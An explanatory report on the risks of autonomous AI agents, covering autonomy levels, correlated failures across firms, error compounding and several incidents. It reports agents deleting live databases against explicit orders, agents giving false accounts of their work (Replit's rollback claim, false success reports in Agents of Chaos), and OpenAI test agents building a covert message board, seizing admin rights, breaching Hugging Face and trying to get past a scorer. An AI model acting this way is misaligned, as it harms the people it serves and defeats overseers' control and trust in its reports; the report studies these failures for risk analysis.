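# Risks of autonomous AI agents: action at scale, correlated failure, speed and blame

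## What is an autonomous AI agent, and who stands behind one?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier and leave a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent built on the same model can send the letter, change the supplier's record and pay the bill. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. The harms researchers discuss range from one wrong payment to the same wrong payment in thousands of firms on the same morning. These harms involve several companies, because the firm that uses an agent has seldom built all of it.

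### How an agent works

Most of the agents now entering business use run on a foundation model, a large model that one company has trained on broad data and on which others build many different products. In these agents, the foundation model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and needs other software to do anything else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides that software into two parts. The "harness" runs a loop in which the model plans the next step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The "scaffold" connects the model to particular tools and services. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an agent, because the loop allows it to try something, register the outcome and change course. When they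 write that an agent "plans", they mean that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they imply nothing about understanding or intent.

Suppose a company sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent runs on one provider's model and is used by 1,000 firms. One of these firms receives a $4,000 invoice by email. The seller's standing instructions require the agent to match each invoice to an order and to pay on time. The model first outputs a request to open the mailbox, and the harness executes the request and returns the text of the invoice. The model next requests the order from the purchasing system. The amounts match, so the model requests the supplier's bank details, then a transfer, then an entry in the ledger.

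Each of these steps needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let the agent use the mailbox, the ledger and the bank account on the firm's behalf. The agent may also have a memory, where it stores notes for later tasks, such as that this supplier changed banks in March. If 300 invoices arrive together, it may start sub-agents, which are further copies that each take a share of the work. Reid and colleagues report that coding agents already do this, and advise that a sub-agent should generally get only some of the permissions of the agent that started it.

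Text from outsiders also enters the loop. An invoice can contain a hidden instruction to send the money elsewhere, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts under a mandate from governments, describes agents in much the same way. In its description, an agent pursues goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, with much less human help or supervision than earlier systems needed.

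### Degrees of autonomy

How much people supervise an agent is largely a choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and the setting in which it works. The web edition from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

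An accounts clerk at one of the 1,000 firms could hold any of the five roles. As an operator, she directs the work and has the agent do single steps. As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the agent. As a consultant, she lets the agent lead and answers its questions, such as whether a new bank account is genuine. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it needs her consent, perhaps for a payment above $10,000. As an observer, she can read the log and switch the agent off.

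In the software, an agent's autonomy depends largely on approval checkpoints, where the harness halts the loop until a person agrees. A firm can place a checkpoint before every action, so that the clerk confirms each step, or use none and let the agent run unattended. The same product can therefore run at very different levels of autonomy in different firms, and a test at one setting may be a poor guide to its behaviour at another.

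Measurements from a coding agent partly support the separation of autonomy from capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. Among the longest runs (the top one in a thousand), the time rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across releases of new models. If better models alone had caused it, one would expect a jump at each release, and Anthropic infers that existing models could work with more autonomy than people give them. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and the new users brought different work. A typical run lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so long unattended runs were rare in early 2026, at least in the one product these figures cover.

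Even so, use has spread quickly, especially in programming. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Programming suits agents because a computer can check much of the output immediately, so errors show up early.

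Other fields have moved more cautiously. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies, including insurers, banks and online marketplaces, and found two common arrangements in mid-2026: internal agents whose output staff or software can check, and customer-facing agents that keep to a narrow task under strict limits. They had not yet seen any company deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. A payments agent that runs unattended in 1,000 firms would go further than most of what they saw, but it is a plausible next step and could be built from parts already on sale.

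### The chain of parties

Five parties have a stake in what the payments agent does.

The model provider trains the foundation model and offers access to it. This training shapes how the model responds to an odd invoice or a hidden instruction, and any change the provider makes to the model affects every product that runs on it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason many products run on models from a few providers.

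The application builder turns the model into an agent product by adding tools, instructions and limits. In the example, this is the company that sells the payments agent. It wrote the rule about matching invoices to orders and decided which checkpoints a customer can switch on. Firms increasingly buy agents from such suppliers, as Reid and colleagues observe, so they no longer need the technical skill to build one.

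Each of the 1,000 firms is a deployer, an organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to the organisation's systems. The firm gives the agent its bank credentials and sets the amount above which a person must approve a payment. The clerk who tells the agent to pay this week's invoices is the user.

People outside the chain may also be harmed. For example, an agent might send a supplier's payment to a fraudster's account. The supplier has no contract with the provider or the builder, never agreed to deal with an agent, and may not know that one was involved.

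Real arrangements can be simpler or more complicated. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its own office. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. Anthropic was both model provider and deployer, and the users were its own staff, so almost everyone involved worked in the same building. With improved models and closer oversight, the agent later did much better there. The same system was then installed at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where the users did not work for Anthropic, and it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

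When the roles belong to different companies, each has information the others need. The provider knows how the model behaved in its own tests but has never seen the firm's ledger, the firm knows its suppliers but cannot inspect the model, and the builder has partial knowledge of the model and the business. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these information gaps, which matters legally because the European Union's AI Act assigns different duties to each role.

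### Where the concern began

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, set out the worry before systems of this kind were in wide public use. They declined to draw a line between agents and other software and named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, meaning that people give the system a goal without spelling out how to reach it;
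- directness of impact, meaning that its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness, meaning that it behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, meaning that its decisions depend on one another over time.

The payments agent has all four to some degree. Chan and colleagues do not count a factory robot as an agent, even one that can run for weeks without an operator, because its actions affect only the product in front of it.

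They also addressed an objection that critics have kept raising since, that the word "agent" distracts from the people responsible. They replied that a system can be an agent while people remain responsible for what it does, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee, who is plainly an agent, causes harm. This seems right, but it leaves open who is responsible among the provider, the builder and the deployer.

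In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar and colleagues considered how many agents might fail together. Training is so expensive that many deployed agents share similar or identical learned components, which may make them fail in the same way at the same time. The evidence at the time was indirect. Several studies had found that the same "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often worked on different models. Anwar and colleagues left open whether different instructions or further training would make agents diverse enough to reduce this risk.

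In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list shared failures among the risks that arise when many agents interact, along with errors spreading from one agent to another and the diffusion of accountability. They point out that because software is easy to copy, a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of running instances. This makes agents cheaper, but it also makes them alike. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about agents built on the same base model, but their report, which covers research up to December 2025, adds that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited.

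### Risk profiles

The usual account of risk for a single agent in a single firm, which Reid and colleagues use, has two elements, the likelihood of a harm and its severity. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* links severity to the stakes of an action and to how easily someone can undo it. It treats scheduling as low-stakes and financial transactions as irreversible.

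The risk profile of a population of agents must include how often they cause harm, how large the harms are, and also whether the harms occur separately or together. An average does not show this dependence between losses.

Suppose each of the 1,000 firms faces a 1% chance per year that its payments agent causes a loss of $100,000. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $1 million a year, whether or not the losses are correlated. If the faults are local and independent, such as a wrong approval limit at one firm and a muddled supplier list at another, the number of losses in a year follows a binomial distribution.

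| Firms with a loss (separate faults) | Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | up to $0.4 million | 2.9% |
| 5 to 15 | $0.5 to $1.5 million | 92.3% |
| 16 to 20 | $1.6 to $2 million | 4.6% |
| more than 20 | above $2 million | 0.15% |

Suppose instead that the only possible fault is in the model or software that all the firms share, so it affects every firm or none.

| Firms with a loss (one shared fault) | Total loss | Probability |
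|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | $100 million | 1% |

The average total loss is $1 million a year in both cases, and each firm has the same 1% chance of the same loss. But in a one-in-a-hundred year, the total loss is about $1.8 million if the faults are separate and $100 million if the fault is shared.

The shared fault is more dangerous, but its track record would also probably make it look safer for a decade, since there is a 90% chance of ten years without any loss (0.99 to the tenth power). With separate faults, some firms lose money practically every year, so people regularly have failures to learn from. Real systems lie somewhere between the two tables, since a firm's own settings and a common model can both cause errors.

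An individual firm's odds are the same in each table, so it has little reason to care which one applies. The difference matters to whoever stands behind many firms at once: the builder that faces 1,000 claims in a week, the builder's model provider, or an insurer that has covered all the firms.

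## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising?

In both tables above, each firm had a 1% chance of losing $100,000. That chance depends partly on how often the model is wrong and partly on whether anyone can stop its mistake before the firm loses money. Suppose a chatbot reads the $4,000 invoice and recommends paying it into a fraudster's account. The firm loses nothing unless the clerk makes the transfer. If an agent with the firm's bank credentials makes the same mistake, it sends the money immediately.

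### What a reviewer is worth

Let n be the number of decisions, p the share of them that the system gets wrong, L the average loss from an error that takes effect, and d the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Then:

- expected harm with review = n × p × L × (1 − d)
- expected harm without review = n × p × L

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 invoices a year, an AI system gets 0.5% of them wrong, and each wrong payment costs $4,000. That makes 50 errors a year, and the firm's expected loss depends on how many a clerk catches.

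| Share of errors caught (d) | Yearly loss with review | Yearly loss without review | Removing review multiplies harm by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $160,000 | $200,000 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 |
| 0.9 | $20,000 | $200,000 | 10 |
| 0.99 | $2,000 | $200,000 | 100 |

The multiplier is 1/(1 − d), which rises steeply as d approaches 1, so a firm with excellent reviewers has the most to lose by removing them. Many firms will keep human review for only some payments. If the clerk approves only payments above $10,000, the first line of the formula applies to those payments and the second applies to the rest, including the $4,000 invoice.

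The formula holds the number of decisions, n, fixed, so it probably understates the harm from agents. Firms buy agents to get more done, and a firm that hands over three times as many decisions can expect three times the harm, even if nothing else changes.

### Permissions, reversibility and silence

The possible loss depends less on the task than on the agent's credentials. An agent that can only draft payments cannot lose money by itself. One with a transfer limit of $5,000 can lose up to that amount per transfer, and one with full control of the account can lose the whole balance, even if all three were given the same invoice to pay. Partnership on AI uses the word "affordances" for what an agent's design enables it to do. It warns that failures become subtler and more likely to spread when an agent chooses its own tools or keeps a memory between sessions.

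The loss also depends on whether someone can reverse the action. Partnership on AI classes payments, sent messages and deleted data as irreversible, but in practice this depends on the arrangements around the agent. A bank may be able to recall a transfer within hours, and a firm can restore a deleted file if it has a copy elsewhere. If people can recover a share r of each loss, expected harm without review falls to n × p × L × (1 − r). But they can recover only losses they know about, and often nothing alerts them to a loss.

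If a bank rejects an agent's transfer, the agent gets an error message and can try something else, but if the agent sends money to the wrong account, it gets the same confirmation as for a correct payment. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival game, found a similar difference. Most of the tested set-ups eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after long trial and error. They had more trouble with steps that nothing prompted them to take, and sometimes omitted the last parts of a job when the game displayed no progress counter for them. Accounting is very different from a survival game, but an agent could make a similar mistake there by paying an invoice without recording it in the ledger. The next run would then find the invoice unpaid and pay it again.

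### Errors over many steps

A task with more steps has more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and nobody repairs a failed step, all N steps succeed with probability q to the power N. At 99% reliability per step, this is about 95% for the five requests it takes to pay one invoice, 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to make a more optimistic point. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability q, the longest task it completes with probability s has H = ln(s)/ln(q) steps. For a 50% success rate, H is about 69 steps when q is 99% and about 693 when q is 99.9%. A model that looks barely better on a test of single steps may therefore complete tasks ten times as long. Firms will presumably respond by delegating longer tasks, which would offset some of the gain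 in safety.

Neither assumption behind the formula holds well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) pooled long runs by many models and found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after a first error. Later steps may be harder, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that task difficulty may explain part of such patterns because errors are not randomly assigned. It also cites an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers inserted wrong outputs into a model's history and its later accuracy fell, which suggests that one error makes the next more likely.

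Repairing errors has the opposite effect, and small differences in how often an agent does it matter a great deal. Suppose that at each step a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up a hidden error, and a run with a hidden error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. If the agent never corrects hidden errors, only 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If it has a 10% chance of correcting them at each step, 44% do, and with a 50% chance, 77% do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a model with the same three states (clean, contaminated, irreversibly failed) and concludes that whether a long run survives depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. But in a set of 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, agents rarely caught their own mistakes.

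*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, therefore treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than a law. It concludes from the evidence that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. It also describes how a long run can become less safe without any single wrong step. Agents compress their records to save space, and the compression may drop a safety rule that has not come up for a while. For example, the payments agent might lose the instruction to phone a supplier before using a new bank account, and then receive a notice that a supplier's account has changed.

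Some errors also persist in the systems that the agent changes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how small mistakes in individual actions can corrupt intermediate data before the agent detects a problem. If the agent saves the wrong bank details for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, even if the agent performs the later steps correctly.

### Two deleted databases

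PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. A coding agent made by Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It responded by deleting the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds.

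The agent had found the access token, a digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

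Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the deletion but disputes his description of the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says customers could already restrict one to a single project and environment, but concedes that the token creation steps did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route gave the widest access. He also reports that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that it recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery. In the end, PocketOS and its customers suffered a weekend of disruption and some cleanup afterwards.

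When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can generate a plausible explanation whatever the cause was. The list does suggest that the rules were in the model's instructions and failed to stop the deletion. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that firms must enforce limits in the token system and the host's software. Railway now holds every deletion request for 48 hours so that the customer can undo it. This supports his conclusion, because it reduces the loss from a repeat of the error without any change to the model.

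A writer at The Daily WTF, a site about software mishaps, blames PocketOS for turning off approval of individual actions. This would explain why nobody saw the request, but it is an inference. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes the approval settings.

The earlier case, from July 2025, involved the coding agent of Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using the agent for nine days to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly ordered a freeze on all changes, eleven times in capitals. The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for both development and live use at the time, which Lemkin had not realised.

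The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back the change. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback function that covered databases. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

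In both cases the agent had access that the customer had not knowingly given it, and a written prohibition did not stop it. The customers got their data back because the hosts had kept copies that the agents had not destroyed, but a bank transfer to a fraudster can't be reversed by restoring a copy.

### Six agents and twenty testers

Incidents of this kind become public because something went badly wrong, and outsiders have to rely on accounts by the companies involved. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead provoked failures deliberately and recorded what happened. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual machine, use email and the chat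 service Discord, and rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to break them.

The study describes eleven cases of failure. Many involved people who had no authority over the agent. One tester invented an urgent problem and got an agent to give him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when the tester asked for the email, the agent supplied it with the number included. A tester also tried to impersonate an agent's owner by changing his display name. This failed in the channel where they had already been talking, because the agent checked his user ID. It worked in a new private channel, and the agent deleted the files that held its memory and instructions.

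Other failures were hidden because the agent reported success. A tester asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually took the drastic step, with the tester's approval, of resetting its own email program, and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail company's server, and the owner had to reinstall the program. Shapira and colleagues regard such false reports as a distinctive risk of agents, because people and other software may base later decisions on them. In another case, a tester asked an agent to monitor a file, and the agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete.

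These results show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often. They also describe five attempts that the agents withstood, including requests to forge an email's sender and alter stored messages. The ratio of eleven failures to five successful defenses means little, because the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several of them tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most of what the agents did.

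A careful firm would give a payments agent much narrower access than these agents had, and that alone would rule out several of the failures. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some of the others. They are less hopeful about prompt injection, because a model receives its instructions and the text it works on in the same form and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

### Three replies

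Advice also does harm, so the difference between advising and acting is a matter of degree. Right after the deletion, for example, Replit's agent gave Lemkin false advice about the rollback that nearly convinced him his data was lost for good. In the formula, a person who accepts everything has a d of zero, and the difference disappears. In practice, some difference remains even with an uncritical clerk, who makes one transfer at a time and may mention an odd one to a colleague, whereas an agent can make hundreds before anyone could stop it.

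Critics of the contrast also argue that much human review was already weak. There is good evidence that reviewers miss many errors because they have too much to check and their attention lapses. If a firm's clerks catch only a fifth of errors, removing them raises expected harm by a quarter, and the firm might do better to spend their wages on automatic limits.

But this assumes that reviewers catch large and small errors equally often. Suppose that of 100 errors, 99 would cost $1,000 each and one would cost $1 million, and that the clerk catches a fifth of the small ones and always catches the large one. She catches only about 21% of the errors, but her review cuts the loss from $1,099,000 to $79,200, about a fourteenth. A firm that wants to know what its reviewers are worth should therefore weight d by the money at stake, because a simple count of missed errors can badly understate their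 value.

The most serious reply is that an agent may make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces. If it does, insisting on a human clerk could cost money and cause more harm. An unreviewed agent does less harm per decision than a clerk whose colleagues check her work if

p(agent) × L(agent) < p(clerk) × L(clerk) × (1 − d),

where d is the share of the clerk's errors that her colleagues catch. Say she gets 2% of invoices wrong, her colleagues catch half of these, and the rest cost $1,000 each. That comes to $10 per invoice. An agent that gets only 0.2% wrong does more harm than the clerk if its average error costs $8,000 ($16 per invoice) and less if the average is $4,000 ($8 per invoice). A lower error rate does not settle the matter without figures for severity.

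Abdelwahab argues that agents err differently from people. He says a person who runs a command knows why, understands the difference between live and test systems, and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to carry on and may make matters worse. This fits the finding that agents seldom recover from a first error, but he gives no figures for people or agents, and engineers have deleted live databases too. The two database cases do not help with the comparison, because nobody has published how many similar tasks agents complete without trouble.

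A fair test would assign invoices at random to clerks and agents and give both the same permissions and later checks. Auditors who did not know who had handled each invoice would then record the number of errors, the money lost and how long each error went unnoticed.

Rare, large errors are the hardest to rule out. If a system handles N cases without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that its true disaster rate is below roughly 3/N. To show that an agent causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 invoices, a firm would need about 30,000 invoices without one, which would take three years at 10,000 invoices a year. The provider would probably have replaced the model by then. All 1,000 firms together handle that many invoices in about a day, but pooling one day's records may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that disasters strike invoices independently. A fault in the shared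 model that appears only after an update or at the end of the financial year could be absent from that day's records.

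## What happens when thousands of agents act at once?

Scale adds to the risk from agents in three ways. Errors that are rare in any one decision become daily events, actions that are harmless one at a time do damage when repeated many times, and copies of an agent can share information and work together.

### Rare errors become frequent

Suppose one decision in 100,000 causes harm, whoever makes it.

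| Who decides | Decisions a day | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 50 | one in 2,000 working days (8 years) |
| 1,000 clerks | 50,000 | one every 2 days |
| One agent | 1,000 | one every 100 days |
| 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 | 10 a day |

The 1,000 agents cause harm 20,000 times as often as the single clerk, but much of this comes from counting more firms. Compared with 1,000 clerks, they cause harm 20 times as often, because each agent makes 20 times as many decisions. A firm that gave its agent only the clerk's 50 decisions a day would see no increase in harm.

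To bring 1,000 agents back to one harmful action in 2,000 days, the builder would have to cut the error rate to one in two billion decisions. The builder could hardly prove it had succeeded, because by the 3/N rule it would need about six billion decisions without a harmful one, which would take the 1,000 agents 6,000 days.

### Harmless actions in bulk

Suppose a supplier's website can answer 50 requests a second, and 1,000 payments agents each check it for new invoices once a minute. Together they send about 17 requests a second, which the site can handle. If the agents' builder then shortens the interval to five seconds, the site gets 200 requests a second and fails. Each firm using an agent would see only that its agent was checking for invoices as intended. A limit on each agent may not prevent this, because whether the site fails depends on the total number of requests from all the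 agents.

Something similar happened in May 2026 at RubyGems, a public registry where Ruby programmers publish and download packages of code. An early report, The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), described more than 150 unusual packages, many with few or no downloads. They contained public pages copied from the websites of British local councils. One such package would have caused no trouble, but the flood led RubyGems to close registration to new users for four days. Existing users could still publish and download. RubyGems also reported a denial-of-service attack, in which traffic overwhelms a site. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* suggests that this attack may have been the flood of packages itself.

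Counts of the packages differ widely. RubyGems removed over 500, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500'den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* gives over 2,000, and the security vendor Mend claims tens of thousands in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. Some packages also ran code on the servers of a related documentation site, and some of these tried to steal the keys that users need to publish packages. RubyGems found no evidence that the thefts succeeded.

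In September 2026, four months after the flood, a non-profit called the Nightingale Collective attributed it to OpenAI's agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had accessed 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. The shared files are better evidence than the label, because anyone can type "oai" and OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also found the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing point, and called OpenAI's involvement very likely.

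OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet during training, and said they were doing benign tasks and retrieving public information. La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still reviewing the incident with RubyGems. TechRadar credits RubyGems with the attribution, but according to Dünya, the registry says its own data do not prove that AI agents made the packages. OpenAI's agents certainly used the registry, but the company's statement does not settle how many of the packages were theirs or whether they tried to steal keys.

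### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two months after the flood, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, all published accounts of the incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

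The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test in closed environments without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store.

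Agents had been misusing this store since May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found the notes and added their own. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the volume of the agents' traffic brought the store down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator rights. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signs as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered a faster response.

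OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave notes in the store and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

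On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, hundreds of them switching from other work. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest.

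Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but that the company did not know whose. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking whether its data were affected. On 19 July an alert about activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI went public on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue,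 as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI writes that they wanted to cheat by finding the solutions, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, which had the agents' recorded reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how to get past this check. OpenAI had never installed the check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

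METR's explanation is more convincing, because agents that could already produce the flags had little reason to steal them. But its investigators could not read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The investigating agents made several errors, and METR can't rule out that they gave it a misleading picture. Its counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its account of why those agents acted as they did.

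### What copies can do together

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way around a control, a single agent will probably not find one. The chance that at least one of N agents does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each agent's chance. For 30,000 agents, that is about 95%. This assumes the agents try independently. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the true figure is probably lower. But if the agents can communicate, one that succeeds can share its method with the rest. In the attack at Hugging Face, one agent posted credentials and hundreds of others eventually joined.

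The agents also divided the work. One with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help others. For example, OpenAI shuts an agent down once it submits its answer, so the agent normally learns nothing about the scorer. Several agents therefore left behind scripts that reported to the board when the scorer ran. A lone agent, however capable, could not have used that information.

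The results also outlasted the agents that produced them. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights.

METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but cited helping their "peers" as a reason to join. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. The more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs.

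The collaboration was often clumsy, though this made little difference to the people the agents attacked. Agents overwrote one another's files, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. They never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and METR is unsure how much the coordination helped or distracted them.

The conditions at OpenAI were also unusual, with impossible tasks, very long runs and some safeguards turned off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its commercial products can cut the tendency to compromise outside systems by more than a factor of 100. In the example above, a 100-fold cut would lower each agent's chance of success to one in a million. The chance that at least one agent succeeds would then be 3% among 30,000 agents, but 95% again among three million.

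OpenAI did not give its agents a message board, but they made one from a shared service, using only the access they needed to install software. METR notes that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. The payments agents at 1,000 firms would normally have no board either, and their tasks give them less reason to cooperate than OpenAI's agents had. A builder that gives all its customers' agents access to the same store should still check whether one firm's agent can leave text there for another's.

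### When scale helps

Large numbers of agents also leave a lot of evidence. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

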